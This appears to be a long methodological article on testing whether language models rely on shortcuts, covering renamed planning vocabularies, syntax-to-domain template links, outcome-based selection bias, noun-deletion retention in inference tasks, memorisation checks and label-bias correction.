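Kharlapenko and colleagues examined QwQ-32B's internal representations of the actions while it reasoned. Over roughly the first 7,000 tokens, its representation of "attack" became more similar to its representations of the words that meant "pick up" in other vocabularies, while its representations of different actions became less similar to each other. The model was apparently working out what each action does, regardless of its name.

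To test whether the representations a model forms late in successful attempts improve its accuracy, researchers inserted them early in new attempts. Accuracy rose by up to 11 points with one vocabulary, but the statistically significant average gains were only 1.4 to 1.8 points. The representations are therefore at most a small part of the explanation. Inserting random noise into the model's early layers also raised accuracy, which suggests that the words' ordinary meanings interfere at first.

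A model can work out what the new names mean and still plan badly. Obadinma and Zhu asked DeepSeek-R1 to translate especially confusing vocabularies back into ordinary terms. It recovered most of the meanings, even for vocabularies with which its plans usually failed, and it planned well once the task used its own translations. It may have struggled to decode the names and plan at the same time. *When Names Disappear* (2025) reports a similar result for computer code. Renaming lowered accuracy, although the models' line-by-line reasoning sometimes looked unaffected. The paper suggests that familiar names sometimes help a model recall a memorised answer.

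In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (October 2026) separated the difficulty of a problem from the readability of its names. They gave Qwen 2.5-72B the same 40 Blocksworld tasks five times, each time replacing more of the names with meaningless ones. The shortest solution to each task stayed the same.

| Share of names replaced | Valid plans |
|---|---|
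| 0% | 67.5% |
| 25% | 62.5% |
| 50% | 47.5% |
| 75% | 37.5% |
| 100% | 40.0% |

The model never replied that it had no plan, although it could have. Instead, it wrote more malformed and illegal actions. Debnath and colleagues attribute the whole drop to the names, which is reasonable because nothing else changed. But that does not show whether the model did worse because it lacked familiar words or just because it lost track of the new ones. Sorting the errors would help distinguish these explanations. A misspelt name suggests trouble keeping track of the names, whereas an illegal action that would make sense given the word's everyday meaning suggests reliance on that meaning.

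The same paper shows why the plain and renamed versions must use the same tasks. On separately generated sets of problems, Qwen 2.5-72B scored 30% on the plain set and 35% on the renamed set, so renaming appeared to do no harm.

### When to use renamed problems

Renamed problems are the better choice when a product has to follow rules in a vocabulary the model has never seen, such as a company's internal codes. Users will supply similar names, so a failure matters whether it comes from a shortcut or from trouble with the names. Renamed problems also suit tasks such as scheduling, where a program can check the answer instead of a human or model.

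Nonsense names are a poor test for a correlation between a sentence pattern and a subject, because renaming removes familiar words but leaves the sentence structure and logic intact. A question like "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" is a better test because it keeps the structure without the meaning. A solvable problem also can't show whether a model will admit that a question makes no sense.

A tester can still use nonsense names to check for reliance on sentence patterns by inventing the facts too. For example, an item could be "Scrill is a town in Florn that dates from 1820. When was Scrill founded?" The question has the same broad part-of-speech tags as "Where is Paris located?", and the model cannot have memorised anything about Scrill. The right answer is 1820, but a model that relies on the pattern to infer that the answer is a place will answer "Florn".

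## Scoring a test of sentence pattern against subject matter

A model that answers "Florn" to one question may have made an isolated mistake. To show that it relies on a sentence pattern, a tester has to compare its scores over many questions, asking each one both with a template from its own domain and with a template from another. Shaib and colleagues presented the main test of this kind in 2025 at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. They first tested models they trained themselves, so that they could decide which template went with which domain, and then adapted the test to finished models such as GPT-4o.

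### Training a model on one template per domain

The training data came from T-REx, a collection of facts drawn from Wikipedia. Each fact links a subject to an object, such as Paris to France. A domain in this experiment is a kind of relation, for example the country a place is in or the genre of a creative work. Shaib and colleagues used 17 relations, gave each its own template, and produced 21,606 training examples about 10,225 subjects. They then fine-tuned the base and instruct versions of OLMo-2, an open model, at each of three sizes: 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters. The instruct versions had already been trained to follow instructions.

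An in-domain test prompt puts Paris into the template that the training data used for countries. A cross-domain prompt puts it into the template of another relation. With the genre template, for instance, the model has to complete "Paris — in the most straightforward terms — evidently shares an established relationship with", and the expected answer is still "France". The 13B instruct model had these scores:

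| Version | In-domain | Cross-domain | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.94 | 0.40 | −0.54 |
| Synonym | 0.93 | 0.42 | −0.51 |
| Antonym | 0.93 | 0.56 | −0.37 |
| Paraphrase | 0.84 | 0.50 | −0.34 |
| Disfluent | 0.13 | 0.24 | +0.11 |

On the exact version, all six models did much worse cross-domain, with drops of 0.41 to 0.57. The average drop was 0.51, the main figure in the paper's abstract. Memorised pairs can't explain the drops, because Paris and France are the same pair in both prompts, so the sentence around the name must have affected the answer.

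Larger models did no better on another relation's template, but they did better on in-domain paraphrases. The 1B instruct model's score fell from 0.93 on the exact wording to 0.53 on paraphrases, while the 13B model's fell only from 0.94 to 0.84. The base models improved with size in much the same way.

### How the models handled nonsense

The study became known for the question "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", and Zewe reports that the models often answered correctly even when the question was complete nonsense. But in the controlled experiment, the six models answered only 7% to 28% of the in-domain disfluent prompts correctly.

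The cross-domain disfluent scores are just as important. A disfluent prompt keeps only the name and the tags of the original. If the tags alone were enough for the model to infer that the answer should be a country, nonsense in the country template should produce "France" more often than nonsense in the genre template. But five of the six models scored slightly lower in-domain, and the sixth scored the same on both. Shaib and colleagues suggest that the models may have come to rely too heavily on well-formed sentences in the training domain.

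Alternatively, the models may have learned the small words in each template rather than the tags. In the published country prompts, the exact, synonym and antonym versions all have "is", "to" and "a" in the same places. The disfluent version keeps "to" but changes "is" to "operates" and "a" to "every". A model that recognised the country template by its small words would do well on the first three versions and badly on the disfluent one, as these models did.

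To separate tags from words, a tester needs several sentences that share the same tags but hardly any words. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026), which cites the study, built such a set to examine models' internal representations. It used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write varied sentences for each tag sequence, then matched every sentence with a "syntax twin" that had the same tags. The average word overlap between twins was 0.1.

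The antonym scores are hard to interpret too. Shaib and colleagues noted that the 13B instruct model's score fell less on antonyms than on synonyms when the template changed, and suggested that the model may rely more on syntax when the meaning is less clear. But greater reliance on the template should cause a larger fall. In the 13B base model, the two falls were almost equal, at 0.49 and 0.50. Some antonym prompts also contain reversals that cancel, so these scores are weak evidence of whether syntax overrides meaning.

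### Whether the template was a wrong cue

The training sentences are often too vague to determine the answer. For example, Catalonia could have "a fundamental association" with Spain, Barcelona or the Mediterranean. During training, only the template and its wording indicated which relation to complete.

Some of the published errors show the consequence. One prompt put Catalonia into the template for "instance of", the relation between a thing and the kind of thing it is. The expected answer was "Spain", but the 7B instruct model answered "province", the kind of answer this template had called for in training. Another prompt was a vague sentence about the United Kingdom that used the country template. The model answered "England", but the expected answer was the UK's capital, London.

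The template is therefore legitimate evidence of the relation in this dataset, much as "not" is of a contradiction. The experiment shows that a model can learn to infer the relation from the form of the sentence. It doesn't show that the form overrides clear wording, which is the failure that matters to a developer. To test for that, the cross-domain prompts would have to name the relation, for example by using the genre template to ask which country Paris is in. A model that still replied with a genre would be following the template despite the wording.

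The experiment would also benefit from a second set of models trained on the same facts, but with several templates per relation. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) calls the two arrangements single-template and multi-template fine-tuning. If the cross-domain drops were smaller in the multi-template models, the link between template and relation would be the likely cause. If the drops stayed the same, the prompts themselves might be confusing.

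### The risk formula

To summarise a model's scores in a domain *d*, Shaib and colleagues define

R(*d*) = E₍*p*,*t*,*e*₎ [ E *M*(*e* | *p*⁻) + E *M*(*e* | *p*⁺) ].

- (*p*, *t*, *e*) is one example from the domain, consisting of a prompt *p*, its template *t* and its entities *e*, such as Paris and France.
- *p*⁺ is a version of the prompt that keeps both the meaning and the template, so it is either exact or synonym. *M*(*e* | *p*⁺) is the probability that the model gives the correct entity in reply.
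- *p*⁻ is a version that keeps the template but breaks the meaning, so it is either antonym or disfluent. *M*(*e* | *p*⁻) is the probability of the same entity, although the prompt no longer asks for it.
- Each E is an average. The two inner ones run over the versions of a single prompt, and the outer one runs over all the examples in the domain.

The formula leaves out paraphrases because they change the template. Its name is misleading because "risk" in statistics usually means expected error, so a low value is good. Here, however, the value rises with the number of original answers, up to a maximum of 2.

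Using accuracy in place of probability gives the 13B instruct model an in-domain risk of (0.94 + 0.93)/2 + (0.93 + 0.13)/2, or about 1.47. Its cross-domain risk is (0.40 + 0.42)/2 + (0.56 + 0.24)/2, or 0.81.

Shaib and colleagues set two conditions that a model must meet before a tester can conclude that it relies on a link between syntax and domain. It must score well on the prompts that preserve meaning, and its in-domain risk must be much higher than its cross-domain risk. The 13B model meets both, with a gap of 0.66.

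The paper calls these conditions necessary, but they are not sufficient. A model that recognises a domain by its vocabulary could meet both without using grammar at all. In-domain, it could get every exact and synonym prompt right and every antonym and disfluent prompt wrong, giving a risk of 1. Cross-domain, it could get every prompt wrong, giving a risk of 0.

Adding the two averages hides the difference between them. About 0.53 of the 13B model's gap comes from prompts that preserve meaning and only 0.13 from prompts that break it. A tester should report the two parts separately, because only the second shows whether the template still works when the words no longer support the answer.

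### The six score profiles

A second way to read the results is to compare the whole pattern of scores with six profiles, which Shaib and colleagues draw as bar charts:

| Profile | In-domain | Cross-domain |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect: the model has not learned the task | Low on every version | Low on every version |
| Correct: it has learned the task and tolerates rewording | High on exact, synonym and paraphrase; low on antonym and disfluent | The same as in-domain |
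| Memorised pair: it has learned that Paris goes with France | High on every version | High on every version |
| Memorised prompt: it has learned the exact training sentence | High on exact only | Not needed for the diagnosis |
| Word link: it connects certain words with the domain | High on exact and synonym; low on antonym and disfluent | Low on every version |
| Syntax link: it connects the template with the domain | High on exact, synonym, antonym and disfluent | Much lower |

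The profiles are more informative than the risk formula because they give each version's score separately. A word link and a syntax link differ only in the in-domain antonym and disfluent scores, so a tester needs good antonym and disfluent items.

The 13B instruct model doesn't fit either profile. Its antonym score of 0.93 points to a syntax link, but its disfluent score of 0.13 points to a word link. The disfluent score is probably more reliable, because the antonym items have faults.

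The charts have no numerical cut-offs, so a tester has to decide before the test what counts as high, low and much lower. Averages can also mix several kinds of behaviour. Suppose a model has memorised 40 of 100 pairs and follows the template on the other 60. It will score 100% on every in-domain version that keeps the template, but 40% on in-domain paraphrases and on every cross-domain version. These scores look like a pure syntax link, even though the model memorised 40 of the pairs. A tester could detect the mixture by checking each pair's results across all its prompts.

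### The procedure for finished models

A tester who did not train the model usually has no dataset with one template per domain. Shaib and colleagues therefore propose a procedure in three steps:

1. Collect templates from data the model was trained on. A counting program can find common tag sequences, or the dataset may come with its own templates. FlanV2, which they used, is a set of training instructions that its makers built by inserting inputs into a fixed list of written prompts.
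2. Combine every input with every template to produce the exact prompts, then write the other four versions of each. With *n* inputs and *m* templates, this gives 4*nm* reworded prompts.
3. Run the exact prompts. For each input, the templates on which the model answers correctly count as in-domain, and the rest count as cross-domain. Then run the reworded prompts and compare the scores of the two groups.

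If a model answers "France" with templates 1, 2 and 4 but not with 3 and 5, then templates 1, 2 and 4 are in-domain for Paris, and 3 and 5 are cross-domain. If it answers correctly with all five, the procedure drops the pair because there are no cross-domain templates to compare.

A domain is now a whole dataset. The main results come from Sentiment140, in which a model labels tweets as positive, negative or neutral, and e-SNLI, a version of the inference task with premises and hypotheses. A program checks whether the model's reply contains the correct label. Newsroom, a set of news articles to summarise, has no labels, so the program measures how many two-word sequences a summary shares with a reference summary and counts the summary as correct if the result is above a cut-off.

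### Results for four models

Of the four models, only OLMo-2-7B is known to have been trained on these datasets. Each cell gives the in-domain score followed by the cross-domain score.

| Dataset and model | Synonym | Antonym | Disfluent | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sentiment140** | | | | |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.85 / 0.48 | 0.46 / 0.33 | 0.15 / 0.14 | 0.59 / 0.24 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.33 / 0.33 | 0.67 / 0.22 | 0.83 / 0.56 | 0.50 / 0.67 |
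| GPT-4o-mini | 1.00 / 0.44 | 0.50 / 0.44 | 0.25 / 0.44 | 0.88 / 0.67 |
| GPT-4o | 0.69 / 0.36 | 0.50 / 0.14 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.75 / 0.57 |
| **e-SNLI** | | | | |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.61 / 0.46 | 0.35 / 0.29 | 0.33 / 0.31 | 0.48 / 0.43 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.84 / 0.81 | 0.53 / 0.53 | 0.60 / 0.56 | 0.72 / 0.73 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.53 / 0.22 | 0.58 / 0.41 | 0.63 / 0.50 | 0.16 / 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 0.44 / 0.21 | 0.89 / 0.72 | 0.89 / 0.74 | 0.33 / 0.21 |

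Shaib and colleagues conclude that even large, fully trained models rely on links between syntax and domain. They emphasise the synonym scores on Sentiment140, which fell by 0.37 for OLMo-2-7B, 0.56 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.33 for GPT-4o.

By their own profiles, however, a syntax link also requires high in-domain scores on antonym and disfluent prompts. On Sentiment140, OLMo-2-7B scored 0.46 on antonym prompts and 0.15 on disfluent ones, and GPT-4o-mini scored 0.50 and 0.25. Both models' results are closer to the profile of a word link. The antonym scores are especially doubtful because the original question's label still counts as correct after the question has been negated.

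On e-SNLI, GPT-4o scored 0.89 with both the antonym and disfluent prompts but only 0.44 with the synonym prompts. Random guessing among the three labels would give 0.33. The synonym and disfluent prompts have the same tags, so reliance on the template can't explain why nonsense instructions worked twice as well as sensible ones. The scoring program may be partly responsible. If the synonym prompts led GPT-4o to word its answer differently, a search for "entailment" would have missed correct replies. A tester with a result like this should read a sample of the replies before interpreting the score.

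The results that best fit a link between sentence pattern and subject matter are in the paper's appendix. On the Sensemaking dataset, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.78, 0.72 and 0.78 on in-domain synonym, antonym and disfluent prompts, and 0.57, 0.48 and 0.46 on the cross-domain ones. Results on the Newsroom dataset were mixed. GPT-4o's synonym score fell from 0.81 in-domain to 0.38 cross-domain, but GPT-4o-mini's antonym score rose from 0.47 to 0.70.

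### When only the instruction is scrambled

In the controlled experiment, the name was the only meaningful expression in a disfluent prompt. In the tests on finished models, Shaib and colleagues scrambled only the instruction and left the tweet, article or pair of sentences intact. In the published Sentiment140 examples, the list of labels was also intact.

Suppose a prompt consists of a cheerful tweet, a string of random words and the list "positive, negative, neutral". Most people would guess that they should label the tweet, and would choose "positive". A model that does the same has made a sensible inference from the text and the labels. It may not have used the grammar of the random words, so a correct answer is not in itself a fault.

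This also weakens the diagnosis of Llama 4 Maverick. Its e-SNLI scores hardly changed between in-domain and cross-domain prompts, which Shaib and colleagues took as a sign of memorisation. But when the input is intact, a model that works out the answer by comparing the premise with the hypothesis, whatever the instruction, would produce the same flat profile as one that remembers the answer.

The input can determine a model's answer even when the instruction clearly asks for something else. In *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, Farajidizaji and Raina (2026) gave Qwen3.5 models of five sizes a text and asked for the opposite of its sentiment. The smaller models often gave the true sentiment anyway, while the larger ones mostly complied. In a similar test, the models had to choose a wrong answer to multiple-choice questions about a passage. On questions it could answer under normal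 instructions, the smallest model still chose the right option 96% of the time, compared with 4% for the largest.

The small models were evidently performing the usual task regardless of the instruction. An antonym prompt that leaves the tweet intact can trigger the same behavior, which the tester might mistake for reliance on the template. To check for this, the tester can run each item with only the tweet and the labels. If the model scores as well as it did with the nonsense instruction, the template did not improve its score.

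### Sorting prompts by the model's own answers

A more basic problem is that the third step of the procedure classifies a template as in-domain if the model answered correctly, regardless of which domain the template came from. A template written for tweets becomes "cross-domain" for any tweet that the model mislabels with it. If the results included a column for the exact version, it would show 1.00 in-domain and 0.00 cross-domain for every model, by construction.

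Sorting by outcome can produce a gap on the reworded prompts too. Suppose the pairings of an item with a template differ in difficulty for reasons unrelated to domain. Half have a true accuracy of 0.9, meaning that the model would answer nine out of ten trivially different wordings correctly, and the other half have a true accuracy of 0.3. Suppose also that replacing words with synonyms makes no difference to the model. The tester runs 1,000 exact prompts, one for each pairing:

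| | Easy pairings | Hard pairings | Expected accuracy on synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on exact, so "in-domain" | 450 | 150 | (450 × 0.9 + 150 × 0.3) / 600 = 0.75 |
| Wrong on exact, so "cross-domain" | 50 | 350 | (50 × 0.9 + 350 × 0.3) / 400 = 0.375 |

The example has no domains. The synonym score is half as high outside the "in-domain" group only because that group contains more of the easy pairings.

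More generally, if accuracy across pairings has mean μ and variance σ², the expected gap is σ² / (μ(1 − μ)). Here μ is 0.6 and σ² is 0.09, which gives 0.375. The gap is zero only if every pairing is equally difficult.

Real pairings vary in difficulty. Sadrieh measured how much results for individual examples varied with the wording of the prompt. On average, 54% of that variation came from the interaction between the wording and the example, and on two tasks the share was over 70%. A single template was rarely the best or worst for all examples.

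Some template effects are unrelated to subject matter. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) moved the instruction and the list of labels in front of the input, away from where the model had to answer. This lowered accuracy for all five models tested on two datasets of short texts. On two reasoning benchmarks, the same change made little difference and sometimes helped. A tester who sorted those prompts by outcome would find more of the rearranged ones in the "cross-domain" group.

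Dropping the items that a model gets right with every template reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Suppose the difficulty in the example comes from the items, and each item appears with five templates. An item that the model has a 0.9 chance of getting right each time then has a 59% chance of five right answers, so most of the easy items drop out. The expected in-domain score falls from 0.75 to about 0.61, while the cross-domain score stays at 0.375. Items that the model gets wrong with every template remain in the cross-domain group and keep its score low.

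The invented gap of 0.375 happens to be close to OLMo-2-7B's synonym gap of 0.37 on Sentiment140. This doesn't prove that the real gap is an artefact, because nobody knows how much the difficulty of the real pairings varied. The other columns offer better evidence. A paraphrase doesn't keep the template, so a model that relied on the template should gain little from a paraphrase of an in-domain prompt. OLMo-2-7B's paraphrase score fell by 0.35 between the groups, almost as much as its synonym score. A disfluent prompt keeps almost nothing of the instruction except the tags, and the model's score on those prompts fell by only 0.01.

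Differences in difficulty between the two groups would produce this pattern. Easy items stay easy under any sensible instruction, and the model seldom gives the right label for either group under a nonsense instruction. A link to particular words would also fit the pattern, since a paraphrase often repeats some words of the original, but a link to the template fits poorly.

Researchers encounter a related bias when they tune prompts. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that choosing a set-up for its score and then reporting that score gives results that are consistently too high. Shaib and colleagues avoid the crudest form of this error by collecting new answers to the reworded prompts. But those prompts use the same items and templates that the sorting selected, so the difference in difficulty carries over.

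The controlled experiment doesn't have this flaw. Each relation had its own template before anyone tested a model, so the model's answers could not affect which prompts counted as in-domain.

### A partition fixed in advance

The tester can avoid this problem by classifying the templates before running the model. If the training data are available, the tester counts how often each template occurs in each domain and sets a cut-off for treating it as in-domain. Otherwise, the tester can classify templates by their origin, so that a template taken from geography questions is in-domain for geography and cross-domain for everything else. In the example with 1,000 pairings, a classification made without using the model's answers would, on average, give both groups the same mix of easy and hard pairings, and both would score 0.6.

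Cross-domain prompts must keep the original task. Putting a tweet into a summary-request template would change the task, and the model would be right not to give a label. The tester should choose words that fit the other domain's tags and form a question with the original answer. For example, "What food do they eat in Paris?" has a template that Shaib and colleagues associate with cuisine. "What country do they govern from Paris?" has the same tags, and its answer is "France".

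Some templates are awkward in any domain, so the tester also needs to ask both kinds of question with both templates. Here are invented scores for two models:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Country questions, geography template | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Country questions, cuisine template | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Food questions, geography template | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| Food questions, cuisine template | 0.85 | 0.55 |

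On country questions alone, the two models score the same, and both seem to depend on the geography template. Adding the food questions shows that they differ. Model A loses 0.30 whenever the template comes from the other domain, as expected if it links syntax to subject matter. Model B loses 0.30 whenever the question uses the cuisine template, even for food, so that template is harder for it. The number to report is the average advantage of the template from the question's own domain, which is 0.30 for Model A and 0 for Model B.

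A tester may still want to use the model's accuracy to find out which templates it has learned. The tester should then classify the templates with one set of questions and score them with another, so that a lucky answer or an easy item doesn't count twice. The tester could still select templates that are easy in every domain, so the comparison with a second domain remains necessary.

### Reasoning models and later studies

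Shaib and colleagues acknowledge that they are uncertain about the training data of GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick, and that they did not test reasoning models or models trained on step-by-step solutions. A model that reasons before answering might notice that an instruction is meaningless, or it might reconstruct what the user probably meant. We can't tell which is more likely from the scores of GPT-4o and OLMo-2.

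No direct replication appears to have been published by early December 2026, but several later studies have tested parts of the question. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) tested 23 models, with about 0.3 billion to 235 billion parameters, on reworded versions of three benchmarks. It changed vocabulary and sentence structure separately, for example by replacing words with synonyms or turning active sentences into passive ones, which is useful for measuring sensitivity to syntax. But the study can't show whether a model associates a template with its subject matter, because all the rewordings preserve the meaning and none borrows a template from another domain.

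Talman and Chatzikyriakidis included GPT-4o and a reasoning model, Grok 4.7, in their November 2026 study, but they removed or shuffled words within each question and did not exchange templates between domains.

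## Ruling out other explanations of the scores

A model can get the scores that a tester expects from a shortcut without taking that shortcut. It may have memorised the test items, already know the answers, or favour one label whenever a question looks strange. The rewording may also have made the questions harder. And a model can pass a test of one cue by relying on another that survived the rewording. Each of these explanations has its own control:

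| Other explanation | Control | Result that supports the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The model memorised the items | Repeat the test on newly written items of the same kind | The suspicious pattern disappears |
| It already knew the answers | Remove the passage that should supply the answer | Accuracy hardly falls |
| It favours one label | Correct each label's score for the model's general preference | Accuracy recovers |
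| The reworded questions are harder | Change only a detail that cannot affect the answer | The model does as well as before |
| Another cue survived the rewording | Remove the words that carry that cue | Accuracy falls most on items that had the cue |

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis used all of these controls except the fourth in their study of eight large language models. Their main task was natural language inference. They deleted every noun, or every word of some other type, from the items and measured the remaining accuracy. In similar earlier experiments, people found many of the resulting items difficult or impossible to label. A model that still labels them correctly is probably using something other than the meaning of the premise and hypothesis.

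### The retention formula

Models start from different accuracies, so Talman and Chatzikyriakidis compare them by retention, the share of above-chance accuracy that survives the change:

*R* = 100 × (*a*′ − *c*) / (*a* − *c*)

Here *a* is the accuracy on the original items, *a*′ is the accuracy on the changed items, and *c* is the accuracy of guessing. RoBERTa, fine-tuned on the inference dataset MNLI, scored 87.8% on the original items and 72.8% without nouns. With three labels, guessing gives 33.3%, so RoBERTa's retention is 100 × (72.8 − 33.3) / (87.8 − 33.3), or 72%. Subtracting *c* means that a model reduced to guessing has a retention of 0%. Without the subtraction, RoBERTa's retention would be 83%, and it would still be 38% if removing the nouns had reduced the model to guessing.

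Román Jaimes argues that *c* for this task should be the accuracy of a classifier that sees only the hypothesis, because any accuracy below that may come from spurious correlations. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis trained a simple classifier of this kind, which scored 54.3% on MNLI. Setting *c* to 54.3% lowers RoBERTa's retention from 72% to 55%.

Retention also becomes unstable when the original accuracy is close to chance. On one part of another dataset, the open model OLMo 3 7B scored about 50% on the original items. Its retention without nouns was 3% with no examples in the prompt and 18% with five, even though its accuracy differed by less than 3 points.

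### MNLI and ANLI

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis compared MNLI with ANLI, a later dataset whose annotators had to write hypotheses that fooled strong models. This made the usual giveaway cues less useful to the annotators, so ANLI should contain fewer of them. The table gives each system's retention after the removal of all nouns:

| System | MNLI | ANLI |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa (fine-tuned) | 72% | 24% |
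| OLMo 3 32B | 70% | 19% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 68% | 14% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 63% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 56% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49% | 25% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 47% | 25% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 36% | 23% |
| Grok 4.7 (reasons first) | 43% | 38% |

The systems that answer directly kept 36% to 72% on MNLI but only 14% to 29% on ANLI. The two OLMo models kept almost the same share on MNLI, so size made little difference. The gap between the MNLI and ANLI results must therefore come largely from the datasets.

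The difference between the MNLI and ANLI results may not come from cues. When the researchers deleted numbers instead of nouns, the four open language models kept 96% to 98% of their original performance on MNLI but only 65% to 71% on ANLI. ANLI questions evidently depend more on particular details, so deleting the nouns may also remove more of what a careful reader would need.

Grok 4.7, the only reasoning model in the study, kept almost as much on ANLI as on MNLI. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis advise caution about this result because they tested the model on only 400 items per task and could not correct its scores for label bias. One model is also too few to tell whether reasoning models in general show so little difference between ANLI and MNLI.

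### Checking for memorisation

MNLI is old and widely copied, so its items may have been in the models' training data. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis looked for signs of this in three ways.

First, they hid a word in each item and asked Qwen3.8-27B to guess it. In tasks with two sentences, it recovered 43% to 70% of the hidden words, but this was not strong evidence of memorisation because the hidden word often appeared in the other sentence. When they hid only words that occurred once in the item, the rate fell to between 23% and 35%, and was about the same for ANLI as for MNLI.

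Second, they measured the probability that two of the models assigned to the rarest words in each item, since a model tends to assign higher probability to text that was in its training data. OLMo 3 32B assigned the highest probabilities to those words in the first two parts of ANLI. Qwen3.8-27B showed no such pattern.

Third, they searched the public training data of OLMo 2, the predecessor of the OLMo models they tested, for runs of 13 words from the items. They found the premises of 72% of items in the first part of ANLI and 71% in the second, but only 21% in MNLI. Yet models kept less accuracy on ANLI than on MNLI, the opposite of what memorisation would produce.

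They also compared items whose premises they had found with items whose premises they had not found. Only 7 of 80 comparisons showed a statistically reliable difference, and these went in both directions. Chance alone would produce about 4 such differences if the comparisons were independent.

These results are evidence against the idea that familiarity with the premises protects a model's accuracy. They are weaker evidence about memorised questions and answers. ANLI's premises come from Wikipedia, so OLMo probably saw the source articles but not the test itself. The search found only 1% to 4% of the longer hypotheses, too few to compare with the rest, and it would have missed paraphrased copies.

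Automatic tools are not reliable enough to establish whether a model has memorised a test. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, evaluated three such methods on 25 models, and only 201 of 335 checks gave the right verdict. In one experiment, the CoDeC method flagged every dataset as training data, including those the models had never seen. The most accurate method there needed a comparison set that was certainly unseen and closely resembled the suspect one. With such a set, it was right in 28 of 32 cases, but it gave false alarms when the two sets differed. Zarzecki and colleagues conclude that records of the training data's contents are still the best evidence.

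### Items that no model has seen

New items avoid most of these difficulties. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis took premises from Wikipedia pages written after 1 September 2026 and discarded any that shared a run of 13 words with OLMo's training data. They then used two models that they did not test, Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-5.5, to write hypotheses in two styles. The prompt for the MNLI style included examples from MNLI and the instructions given to its annotators. The prompt for the cue-free style prohibited the best-known cues, such as negation in contradictions.

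Fourteen volunteers labelled the items without seeing the intended answers. The researchers kept an item only if every label matched the intended one and nobody had reported a problem. Of the 368 items left, 168 were in the MNLI style, 148 were cue-free, and 52 were pairs of sentences from different versions of the same Wikipedia article. The hypothesis-only classifier scored 65.5% on the MNLI-style items and 41.9% on the cue-free ones, so the hypothesis alone revealed more about the answer in the MNLI-style items.

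If memorisation had kept scores high on MNLI, the models should have lost that advantage on new items, whatever their style. The results were:

| Words left in the items | Measure | MNLI style | Cue-free |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Accuracy | 98–100% | 93–98% |
| All except nouns | Retention | 50–75% | 37–57% |
| Only nouns and verbs | Retention | 42–59% | 62–74% |

When nouns were removed, all eight models kept more of their score on the MNLI-style items than on the other items. When only nouns and verbs were left, the reverse was true for all seven models tested on this version. That version leaves out "not", "no" and "never", which are among the strongest cues for contradiction in MNLI. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis therefore conclude that the models were using such cues.

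Comparing two styles of new item is also better than comparing new items with old ones. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026), a collection of dated puzzles, includes 254 posted after the training cut-offs of most of the models tested. It warns that this subset cannot separate the effect of having seen a puzzle from that of a change in difficulty over time.

The new items make memorisation a very unlikely explanation of the pattern, but they don't prove that the models took a shortcut. A model that reads both sentences could produce the same reversal. Suppose the premise is "The council met on Tuesday":

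| Version | MNLI-style contradiction: "The council did not meet" | Cue-free contradiction: "The council met on Friday" |
|---|---|---|
| Nouns removed | "The met on" / "The did not meet": still a contradiction | "The met on" / "The met on": contradiction gone |
| Only nouns and verbs kept | "council met Tuesday" / "council did meet": contradiction gone | "council met Tuesday" / "council met Friday": still a contradiction |

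Here "not" is both a cue and a legitimate part of the meaning. Only 39% of the MNLI-style contradictions contain a negation word, so this could explain some of the difference but not all of it. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis acknowledge that the two styles differ in more than their cues, since the cue-free items have longer hypotheses. Most items had only one annotator, and none of the volunteers was a native English speaker.

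A further comparison, on MNLI itself, gives mixed support to the shortcut explanation. The researchers separated the items that the hypothesis-only classifier got right from those it got wrong. On the items the classifier got right, OLMo 3 32B's score fell 7.5 points less when they removed the nouns and 18.1 points less when they removed the whole premise, but it fell more when they left only nouns and verbs. Qwen3.8-27B and the smaller OLMo model showed the same pattern. The commercially hosted models did not, and GPT-4o's score without nouns fell 9.2 points more on the items the classifier got right.

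Talman and Chatzikyriakidis do not explain this difference. The hosted models may have memorised MNLI, or they may use cues that the classifier cannot detect. For example, a hypothesis-only classifier cannot detect word overlap because its input does not include the premise.

### Correcting for a favourite label

Strange questions can make a model favour one answer. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave its most common answer to 52% of the original MNLI items, but to 87% of the same items with the nouns removed. Its retention was 22% based on those answers, and 49% after a correction for label bias.

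The correction uses a model's scores for every possible label, not just its final choice. For each version of the test, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis calculate each label's average score over all the items and subtract it from that label's score on each item. They then take the label with the highest remaining score. This removes a constant preference, such as a high score for "neutral" on every item, but keeps the differences between items.

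Yan, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Wrong Prediction, Right Answer*, give an example with a more extreme bias. Qwen3.5-9B answered "unknown" to 999 of 1,000 logic problems whose answers were evenly divided between "true", "false" and "unknown". On one problem, where the right answer was "true", its scores were as follows (a less negative score means a more probable answer):

| Answer | Original score | Correction | Corrected score |
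|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown | −3.49 | 0 | −3.49 |
| True | −5.89 | +3.25 | −2.64 |
| False | −6.18 | +1.55 | −4.63 |

The researchers applied the same corrections to every problem. They chose these corrections, without using the correct answers, so that the three answers would come out in roughly equal numbers on a separate set of problems. Accuracy rose from 33% to 60%.

Balancing the answers does not raise accuracy by itself. To confirm this, Yan and colleagues randomly reassigned the corrected answers to different problems, keeping the number of each answer the same. On a balanced test this should give about 33% accuracy, so the rest of the 60% must come from information in the model's original scores about individual problems. But the corrections don't reveal the source of that information, and they could also raise the accuracy of a model that uses a shortcut.

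Both methods need care when one answer is right most of the time. If "no answer" is correct for nearly every item in a nonsense test, subtracting the average score would penalise a model for correctly preferring it. Such a test needs a fair share of answerable items before a tester applies the correction.

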